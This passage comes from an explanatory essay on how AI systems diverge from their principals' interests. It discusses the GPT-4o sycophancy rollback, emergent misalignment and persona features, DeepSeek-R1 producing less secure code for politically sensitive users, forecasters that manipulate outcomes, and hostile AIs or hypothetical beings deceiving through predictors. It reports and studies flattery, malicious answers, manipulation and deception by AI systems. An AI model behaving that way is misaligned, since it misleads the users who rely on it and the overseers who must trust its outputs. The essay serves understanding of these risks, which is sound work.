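Users still liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked the political ones less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. A simple model shows how one proxy could help in general and mislead on politics. Let h be how much a user values a tweet, y how much engagement it gets, and e everything else that draws engagement, so that again y = h + e. The best straight-line estimate of value changes with engagement at the rate

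[Var(h) + Cov(h, e)] / Var(y).

If e is unrelated to value, this rate is positive, and a feed that selects for engagement also selects for value, though inefficiently. If the tweets that provoke people most are also the ones they value least, the covariance is negative. If its magnitude exceeds Var(h), the rate is negative too, and the feed shows people more of what they would rather not see. The ratings would be consistent with a weak positive relationship for tweets overall and a negative one for political tweets.

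Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so Twitter, which deployed the ranking, was getting something it wanted while users were getting political tweets they said they didn't want. The user's interests are also hard to determine, since the same person replies to an angry tweet and later tells a researcher that they would rather not have seen it. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from tweets users said they valued. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about as common. This result comes from a pool of only about twenty tweets per person, but it suggests that a proxy closer to people's stated wishes would have its own slant.

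The experiment measured what the feed showed people at one moment and how they felt right after reading it. Whether such feeds have lasting effects on people is much less certain. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking program on users' political hostility over periods of up to three months.

It is debatable whether a ranking program is a system without goals. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), an opinion article, calls all current AI systems "optimization engines" that pursue the goals people give them. One of its examples is YouTube promoting controversy to keep people watching, but later research, summarised by Milli and colleagues, weakens that example by showing that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. The term "optimization engine" fits a system that optimises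 as it runs, but not every system that has been optimised. The health-risk score does no search when it scores a patient. A ranking program does a very shallow search, because it compares tweets and picks those with the highest predicted engagement.

Still, that search is not aimed at anger. The program ranks angry tweets higher because, in past data, people engaged with them. If users stopped replying to angry tweets, a program with fixed weights and no fresh data about its users would go on favouring them. If the company kept retraining the program on new clicks, the feed would adapt, but mostly because of the training.

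### Chatbots trained on approval

Human approval is an important proxy in chatbot training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The relative weight of the signals shapes the model's final behaviour.

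On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of these changes, so the role of the user ratings is plausible but not established.

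OpenAI's checks before release mostly measured the same thing as the faulty signal. The update did well on standard behaviour tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. Two days later, it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

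OpenAI developed and deployed the model, and the people chatting with it were the users. The model diverged from OpenAI's stated intent, because the company's published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. It also diverged from the interests of users who needed honest advice, even though many of them pressed the thumbs-up button and so gave the approval that OpenAI had measured.

Sycophancy had occurred before, and in more than one company's models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from several developers in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but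 the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether this does harm, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that challenged them. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right afterwards and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system rather than a person did not weaken its influence on their judgement.

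The participants also rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the sycophantic model. This makes approval a poor proxy for helpfulness, since people preferred the replies that distorted their judgement. The comparison had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement, so some of the difference may come from the challenging model making people doubt themselves.

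Cheng and colleagues also did not test where the tendency comes from. They say that training for immediate user satisfaction has "likely" pushed models towards appeasement, and that developers have little reason to correct it while users prefer it. The second point describes selection by companies rather than by a training algorithm. A firm that tests several versions of a model and releases the one people like best will tend to choose one that flatters users, even if training never directly rewarded flattery.

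### Tendencies that no proxy explains

In the cases so far, someone could name the measure that stood in for what the principal wanted. Betley and colleagues found a different kind of divergence in 2025. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 requests for code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

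*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training answers were secure, or when the code was insecure but the request presented it as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect, which suggests that the model learned something about the kind of character who would hand over insecure code without saying it was insecure.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and looked for its cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, then tested the resulting models on 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on subtly wrong advice produced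 slightly more misalignment than training on absurdly wrong advice.

The loss of refusals learned in safety training cannot fully explain why the fine-tuned model became misaligned. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree.

They then examined the model's internal activity with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks the activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning, then narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled the behaviour. The most important one corresponded to a "toxic persona". When the researchers artificially strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they suppressed it in the fine-tuned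 models, malicious answers became rarer. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the feature helps cause the behaviour.

Later work supports and extends this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, and strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the relevant internal directions before any harmful fine-tuning. The most likely explanation is that a model learns to represent malicious characters from ordinary human writing, and that narrow training on bad answers makes one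 of them more active everywhere.

The cause of emergent misalignment is still partly unknown. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, rather than only shifting it towards a bad one. It proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while a second training objective preserves the model's answers in its other roles. If the usual assistant still turned malicious, the shift alone would be enough to explain the effect.

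The researchers were the principals in these experiments, and they wanted to see the effect. The worrying case is a company that fine-tunes a model on flawed examples without realising it. How often this would cause broad misalignment is uncertain. With human-written data, Wang and colleagues found it only when the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The effect was also easy to reverse, as 200 harmless examples were enough to remove it fully from a model trained on insecure code. That is reassuring for developers but only weak evidence that the model had no goals, because even a model with goals would have few ways to resist an algorithm that is rewriting its weights.

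The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 may be a related case outside the laboratory. The security company CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks, combined each with 121 different descriptions of who the code was for, and sent each combination five times (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). Without any added description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. Mentions of the Uyghurs or of the banned religious movement Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure, though none of these details was relevant to the tasks.

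The headline comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Fifty tasks sent five times each produced 250 answers, of which 68 (27.2%) were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Among 120 comparisons, chance alone could easily produce a gap that large once or twice. The case depends more on the fact that several politically sensitive descriptions had the same effect. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked for a website for a Uyghur community and got severe security flaws every time, including an administration page open to anyone. A request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws.

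CrowdStrike says it does not know the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for particular groups. It conjectures that training to satisfy Chinese rules on political content taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association spread to its code, as in emergent misalignment. Nobody has tested this by comparing versions of the model with and without such training. The model's refusals are easier to connect with political content. It declined 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the task in detail in its reasoning.

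Insecure code works against the user, the programmer who asked for it. If CrowdStrike's conjecture is right, it doesn't serve DeepSeek's purposes either. If DeepSeek had instead trained the model to write insecure code, the model would be serving its developer against its user, and the goal behind the harm would belong to people at the company.

### Implicit agency or fixed disposition

Researchers who agree on these facts about sycophancy can still disagree about what kind of thing it is. Bengio and colleagues give it as a present-day example of misalignment, and think such problems stem from *implicit agency*, goal-directed behaviour that training produced and no designer specified. They argue that reinforcement learning from human ratings rewards outputs for their effects on raters, which creates pressure towards outputs that steer people instead of simply answering them. Steven Adler,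 a former safety researcher at OpenAI, used similar language about the GPT-4o update when he told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals" from those the company wanted.

Sycophancy can also be seen as a fixed disposition. Training may have favoured agreement because raters liked it, and so produced a model that agrees whenever a user expresses a view. Such a model would not have the goal of winning approval, just as the health-risk score does not have the goal of saving money on Black patients.

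The answer depends partly on what it means to care about consequences. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that training models to please means training them to "care" about what their outputs lead to. A footnote defines caring in a minimal sense: the consequences of a system's outputs "in some way influence the system's outputs". Any model trained on ratings meets this definition, because the ratings of its earlier outputs shaped its weights. Bacteria care about antibiotics in the same sense, because past exposure selected for resistance. Goal-directedness is a stronger condition, which requires the trained model to choose a flattering answer because of the approval it will bring, and to choose a different answer when that would bring more approval.

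Researchers could test this difference by keeping the model's weights fixed, arranging for flattery to stop winning approval, and checking whether the flattery stops. For example, they could have the model talk to a user who presses thumbs-down after every compliment and thumbs-up after every criticism, and show the model these ratings. A model with a fixed disposition to flatter would continue at roughly the same rate. A model that was seeking approval would become critical, and if the user later began rewarding something unusual, such as answers in rhyme, it would start to rhyme.

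OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt reduced flattery without retraining, but it can't settle whether the model was seeking approval. The change altered the model's instructions and left the rewards for flattery as they were. A model with no interest in approval could have become less flattering because it had learned to follow instructions. An experimenter should also not have the user say that they hate compliments, since the model could treat that as an instruction.

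Even with ratings alone, continued flattery would be more informative than a change in behavior. If the model could clearly read the ratings and kept flattering a user who had repeatedly punished it for doing so, approval-seeking would be a poor explanation. If it changed, it might be seeking approval, or it might only be continuing a pattern in the conversation, as language models learn to do from ordinary text. Researchers could test which by showing the model the same ratings but telling it that they came from an earlier user whose opinion no longer counts. A model that continues patterns would probably still follow the old ratings, whereas one that sought approval would try to find out what the new user liked.

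The answer affects how a developer should correct sycophancy. If sycophancy is a fixed disposition, removing the compliments through an instruction or a better reward signal may be enough. If the model is seeking approval, a ban on compliments could lead it to please users in ways that are harder to notice, such as leaving out facts they would not want to hear.

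## Can accurate predictions harm the person who relies on them?

The American health-risk score did harm because its manufacturer trained it to predict cost instead of health. Training a *predictor*, a system that only gives accurate probabilities or likely continuations, on exactly what its principal wants to know would avoid that mistake. But accurate answers could still do harm, because people act on forecasts and their actions can change what happens. A *performative prediction* changes the chance of the event it predicts. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), this happens whenever a model makes predictions about people.

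Publishing a forecast can make it true or false. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the worry about this effect to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form for machine learning in 2020.

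### Self-consistent forecasts

Suppose a newspaper's program publishes the probability q that a certain bank will fail this month. Let f(q) be the probability of failure once readers have seen the forecast. The forecast is *self-consistent* if f(q) = q, because the published figure then matches the chance it produces. Say that depositors ignore any forecast below 50%, which leaves the bank with a 10% chance of failing. At 50% or above, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 99%:

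f(q) = 0.10 if q < 0.5, and f(q) = 0.99 if q ≥ 0.5.

The two self-consistent forecasts, 0.10 and 0.99, are each accurate once the newspaper has published them, but their expected errors differ. If an event has probability q and the forecast is q, the expected squared error is q(1 − q), which is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the first forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the second. The forecast that ruins the bank has about a ninth of the error, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict.

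If the newspaper tested many programs on many such banks and kept the one whose published forecasts had the lowest error, it would keep one that predicts failure. This could happen even if neither the newspaper nor the program wanted any bank to fail. The readers who relied on the forecast would lose their savings, even though the newspaper's records would show that the program was very accurate.

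The result depends on how the newspaper chooses its forecasts. It might instead keep one program and repeatedly replace its forecast with the failure rate that followed it. A forecast that began at 30% would move to 10% and stay there, while one that began at 60% would move to 99%. This procedure neither favours ruin nor avoids it.

Some situations have no self-consistent forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If a forecast puts the chance of many infections above one half, the government orders social distancing and few people are infected. If the forecast is lower, the government does nothing and many people are infected. Every forecast is therefore wrong. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), three scholars showed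 in the 1950s that this cannot happen if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast.

Perdomo proves a more general result about *calibration*, which means that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and so on for other figures. A forecaster that may randomise can always be approximately calibrated, however abruptly the outcome responds to the forecast. But he also proves that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have the largest error of any available. Suppose depositors follow the newspaper so closely that f(q) = q. A program that always says 50% is then perfectly calibrated and has an expected squared error of 0.25. Programs that always say 0% or always say 100% both have no error, so comparing their errors cannot show which is safe and which is ruinous.

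### An accurate model that harms patients

In medicine, a forecast often determines who receives a treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. The centre reserves radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to it, so the centre withholds the treatment from the patients it would help most.

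Suppose, as an invented example, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and that 60% of these survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without. While the centre treated everyone, half of all patients survived, and the model correctly predicted survival of 60% for the first group and 40% for the second. The centre then restricts treatment to patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. Survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%, and overall survival falls to 40%.

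Hospitals commonly check such a model by its *discrimination*, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients with the worse forecasts now die more often.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a substantial class of models behaves this way, in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Their simulations produced harmful models with improved discrimination without assuming extreme treatment effects. The opposite can happen too. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them an effective drug, fewer of them have heart attacks, and the model's discrimination falls. A hospital that judged both models by discrimination alone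 might keep the harmful one and withdraw the useful one.

A calibration check would reveal the problem at first, because the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent records, which would make matters worse here. The new version would correctly predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the centre would go on withholding the treatment that could double their chances.

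After that, the records contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours whose survival could expose the mistake. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses the same difficulty with patients in a coma. If doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and the death seems to confirm the prediction even if the patient would otherwise have recovered. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a rule that denies an artificial lung to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. Better technology might raise that chance for some groups, but a hospital that never offers them the machine would not find out. As a partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced.

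It is largely right to blame the centre's rule for the harm rather than the model. The centre needed to know how much radiotherapy would help each patient, but it asked how long each patient would live. Accuracy still does not make a predictor safe, since the centre could not tell from the model's performance that it had asked the wrong question. In the preprint of their work, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) say the best test is a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen care-givers and not to others, and then compares how their patients fare.

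### Forecasts for each possible action

A better question would be how long a patient would live with radiotherapy and how long without it. Boeken and colleagues show that forecasts of this kind can also solve the pandemic problem. "Few infections if the government orders distancing, many if it does not" is correct whatever the government decides. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, because the forecast then cannot change the outcome of a given action.

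A forecast about an action can be tested only if someone takes that action. Suppose a program predicts what share of patients each of two drugs would save, and its developer scores it by squared error on whichever drug the doctor chooses. Drug A would save 60% and drug B would save 5%. If both forecasts are accurate, the doctor chooses A, and the expected error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the program instead predicts that A would save nobody, the doctor chooses B, the expected error falls to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and nobody discovers that the forecast for A was false.

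Boeken and colleagues prove that the standard scoring rules fail in such cases, and they propose two repairs. The first ties the forecaster's score to the decision-maker's outcome, so the forecaster can no longer raise its score by steering a doctor towards the worse drug. The second scores the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the distribution that the forecast produced. The first repair makes the predictor's training depend on whether outcomes are good or bad, which people who want a predictor without goals hoped to avoid.

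### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually dishonest

In the newspaper example, the forecast with the lowest error was at least accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this is unusual. Under a *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, a forecaster expects to score best by reporting its true belief, provided that the report doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues study what happens when the report can affect the outcome, and call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once people have seen it.

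The expected squared error of a forecast q splits into two parts:

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second how unpredictable the event is. At an honest forecast the first part is zero, and a very small change to q hardly raises it. The same change alters the second part at the rate f′(q)(1 − 2q). Unless this rate is zero, the forecaster can lower its error by shifting the forecast slightly in whichever direction makes the event more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, that the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty.

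They also give a bank-run example, in which the chance of a run is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

The honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, with expected squared errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecast of 100% has a lower expected error, 0.054, because announcing it makes the true chance of a run 94.6%. A forecaster that minimized only squared error would therefore announce that a run was certain, which would slightly overstate the risk and badly harm the bank.

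In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated responses, the best-scoring forecasts missed the true probabilities by an average distance of 0.10. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the dishonesty arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit. These rules are impractical because the penalty for a given error must vary enormously from one probability to another. No proper scoring rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but its model covers only yes-or-no events and includes audits.

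Another approach is to adjust the forecast to match the outcome's current probability, treating that probability as fixed, then observe the new probability and repeat. In the example above, a forecaster that began at 55% would fall to 10%, and one that began at 65% would rise to 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, and the starting point determines which one the forecaster reaches, so the procedure doesn't search for the more predictable future.

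These results describe the incentives of a forecaster that knows how people will respond and picks the forecast that leads to its best score. Such a forecaster is already goal-directed. The proofs do not show that an ordinary trained predictor would choose its forecasts this way.

### Learners that change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in deliberately tiny environments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their simplest predictor consisted of two numbers, its guesses for two random quantities. Both quantities averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But whenever the second guess was above 0.5, the first quantity stopped varying at the next step and became perfectly predictable. A second guess just above 0.5 therefore added a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error now but made the next step's task easier.

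Gradient descent on the present error alone almost never produced this trade. Krueger and colleagues then changed only the method of selection, keeping the same measure of performance. They added *population-based training*, which trains many predictors side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the surviving predictors often guessed above 0.5.

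This is a very clear case of a system that manipulates its surroundings without a goal. Its two stored numbers cannot plan, and they would stay the same if a high second guess stopped making the first quantity predictable. The selection process produced the manipulation and preserved it.

A second test had a learner play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned more in the current round, but cooperating improved the next one. The learner was set to count only the current reward, so it should always have defected. Population-based training again often led to cooperation. More surprisingly, so did Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, even without selection among learners. In three of five runs, the Q-learner cooperated 80–90% of the time. A learner that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated, so it tends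 to benefit from its previous move, and Q-learning wrongly attributed that benefit to the current move.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them first. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but also made the users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a learner must be fairly good at its task before it can exploit this kind of opportunity.

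The proposed remedy was to move learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from the changes it had made. This nearly eliminated the problem in most versions of the two small tests but did not work well in the recommender simulation. All these environments were designed to make manipulation possible, and they are much simpler than anything a company would deploy. They show how manipulation can arise, but not how often it does. A company could introduce manipulation by changing its training method, even while keeping the same training target.

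### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

If the trouble comes from scoring forecasts that people have read, one could score only those that nobody has read. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design that does this for an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions. The paper deliberately assumes a worst case in which the oracle is extremely intelligent, cares only about its reward, and could persuade people to release it from confinement if they read the right message.

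In their *counterfactual oracle*, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. If E is the event that the device hides the answer, Y is the outcome and S is a proper scoring rule, the expected reward for answering q is

P(E) × E[S(q, Y) | E].

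Whenever E occurs, nobody reads q, so q cannot affect Y. The best answer is therefore the true probability in a world without the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a causal diagram, in which the state of the actual world no longer influences the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change it. In the first bank example, such an oracle would forecast 10% if that was the bank's risk when nobody had seen a forecast. It would not forecast 99% to get a lower error, because that forecast would only come true if people read it.

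The drawback is that the prediction describes what would happen if nobody read it, so it can be wrong when someone does. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly for the cases where nobody read its predictions, but it remained wrong about the others. For a company that would have made 6, it predicted 6, and the company made 7.8 when people read the prediction. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

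This limitation can be an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. An engineer, for example, needs to know that a dam will fail if nobody hears the warning.

The other drawbacks are practical. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if the device hides 1 in 100, the developers must ask 10,000 questions to get 100 training examples, and must do without those 100 answers. The automatic system must be able to check the result and be safe from manipulation itself. An oracle can predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone commits to trying the treatment when the answer is hidden. Users also must not ask a second oracle the same question when an answer is hidden, because the first could then be predicting a world shaped by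 the second one's answer.

LawZero's design for a predictor without goals borrows from this idea. Fornasiere and colleagues would ask the system how probable an event would be if it answered q, for many values of q, and so recover f without rewarding any particular answer. They admit that getting accurate replies to such questions is an open problem. If several forecasts are self-consistent, they suggest choosing between them by a rule that ignores the consequences, such as taking the one that is least definite about the future. In the newspaper example, this rule would select 10% over 99%, which is the better result. But if the two forecasts were 1% and 90%, it would select 90%, because that is closer to even odds. The rule never selects a forecast because it leads to ruin, but it can still select one that does.

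### Predicting people who have purposes

A counterfactual oracle may have no reason to manipulate its readers and still give them a manipulative answer. In *Contest*, a 2019 call for safe and useful questions to ask such oracles, one entrant suggested asking for the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum in some future period. Another commenter asked what would happen if a hostile AI had written some of those posts. In that case, the oracle would be rewarded for reproducing them accurately.

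Language models trained to continue text are an everyday example of the same problem. People write to persuade, sell, console or deceive, and the most likely continuation of such text serves the same purpose. If someone gives a model half of an exchange between a swindler and his victim, an accurate continuation will contain a skilful attempt to get the victim's money. Fornasiere and colleagues make the general point that a predictor trained on human text learns how people use language to pursue goals, as well as facts about the world.

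*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines what this means for very capable models. It treats a language model as a predictor of what would appear in its training data, and a prompt as evidence about the world that produced the text. To continue what seems to be the start of an excellent research paper, the model in effect has to infer who would have written it. The paper compares this to chess. An exceptionally strong game was probably played by exceptional humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. As AI systems improve, asking a predictor for outstanding work increasingly amounts to asking it to imitate an AI, and that AI might be hostile.

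This risk grows as requests become more demanding. Suppose a user asks for a document from next year that solves a famous unsolved problem. The model estimates a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that people will solve it by then, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hostile AI already exists in secret and would plant a convincing solution to mislead whoever used it. Given that the document exists, the odds are 100 to 1 that the hostile AI wrote it. If the user had asked for something that people had a 1 in 100 chance of producing, the odds would be 100 to 1 that people wrote it. Even if the model is not superintelligent, its best guess at what such an AI would write could mislead people.

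Hubinger and colleagues found a mild sign of this in an early model, GPT-3.5, which ended an essay on the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer". They note that OpenAI's further training may have biased the model towards describing itself this way, so the example is only suggestive.

Hubinger and colleagues consider many remedies and find difficulties with most of them. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, but a hostile AI might get people to write what it wanted. They could describe a world in which AI progress had stopped, for instance after a disaster, but a model that assigned enough probability to a hostile AI already existing might predict that this AI had faked the evidence. They could split a large task into small requests that people could plausibly fulfil, but this helps only if the requests are independent, because feeding surprising answers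 into later requests makes it less and less likely that a human wrote the text. They could also ask only for work that people could probably do. Still, Hubinger and colleagues think that careful prompting of predictors is the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level from such models.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions to influence events. An honest predictor could forecast both that a swindler would probably promise a 20% return and that the promise would probably be false. The risk comes from a system that can only continue text, because it produces the promise without judging whether it is true.

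### Agents inside a hypothesis

In these cases the user's prompt introduces the agent. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 essay that an ideal predictor might introduce one without such a prompt. His argument concerns the *universal prior*, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L, so shorter explanations count for more. The method discards programs that contradict the data and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

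Some short programs describe entire universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of these. Such beings could work out that someone elsewhere makes decisions using the universal prior. They could then arrange the part of their universe that the program outputs as its prediction. For a long time they would make its predictions match the data perfectly, so that their program kept its influence on the overall prediction. When an important decision depended on that prediction, they would switch to a false one that served their own ends.

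The honest explanation would also be among the programs, but it might not have the most weight. It has to specify the laws of our world and where in that world to find the data. The beings can concentrate on the data that matter most to decision-makers, which may take fewer bits to pick out. If the honest program needs 1,000 bits and theirs needs 990, theirs starts with 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times as much weight. Past accuracy cannot correct this, because both programs have predicted the same data equally well.

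One reply is that the universal prior limits the total damage. Suppose the honest program is 1,000 bits long and always right. Whatever the other programs predict, the predictor's total penalty, measured as the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave each actual outcome, cannot exceed 1,000 bits. An error that gives the truth a chance of only 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits to the penalty, so at most 100 such errors can occur. This rules out constant deception, but it is less reassuring if a single well-timed error is enough, and the beings in Christiano's argument would choose when to cause it.

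Other critics question whether the argument applies to anything that people could build. Nobody can run the universal prior, because it requires unlimited computation. A real predictor lacks the computing power to simulate a universe to guess the next word, and a method that penalises slow programs as well as long ones would give very little weight to explanations that require such a simulation. Neural networks also do not learn by trying all programs in order of length. The beings would have to guess correctly which predictors existed elsewhere, what those predictors' users would decide, and whether rival civilisations were attempting the same thing.

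These replies make the literal version of the argument a weak guide to current systems. They are less effective against a more modest version, in which a predictor reasons, without simulating a hostile author's whole world, that such an author could have produced its data. Hubinger and colleagues describe essentially this danger, which requires only that the predictor understands that such authors might exist. The modest version also affects the coordination argument, because a hypothesis containing an agent would give many errors a common cause.

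### Whether the goal is still necessary

Anyone who believes that opposing a principal requires a goal can argue that the swindler has one, as do the hostile AI and the beings in the simulated universe. The usual test for a goal, whether a system finds another route when the first is blocked, supports this argument. If the victim replies that his savings are locked away for five years, a good continuation will have the swindler suggest a loan against the house. If the victim says that his daughter handles his money, the swindler will find a reason not to tell her. The model produces a new approach each time, even though training rewarded it only for accurate continuations. While it continues this exchange, the predictor is goal-directed to the extent that it imitates the swindler well.

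The claim that adaptive opposition needs a goal therefore still holds, but it is less reassuring. A developer can no longer argue that training a system only to predict will keep goals out of its outputs, because the goals can come from the people and machines it predicts.

The imitated goal may also not be directed against the principal. For example, a novelist who asks for the swindler's next letter gets what she wanted. The danger is greater when someone pastes in a real exchange to ask for advice and gets an answer in the swindler's voice. It is greatest when the imitated author would want to influence whoever reads the predictor's output, as the hostile AI in Hubinger and colleagues' scenario would.

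Imitation of an agent cannot explain what happened with the bank forecast, the radiotherapy model or the pair of trained numbers that came to make their own task easier. The depositors and doctors have goals, but the depositors want to keep their savings and the doctors want to save their patients. The harm in these cases comes from how people use a forecast and how they select the next one. Removing every swindler from the training data would not protect the bank's depositors. Their savings depend on whether the newspaper scores its forecasts before or after anyone has read them.

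## Do the failures of current models look like the pursuit of a goal?

A model that keeps flattering its users or giving malicious answers might have a goal or only a habit. Researchers have proposed formal tests to tell these apart. Since 2025 they have also gathered a good deal of evidence on how language models fail, partly by repeating the same question many times and partly by watching models carry out long tasks.

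### Two formal tests

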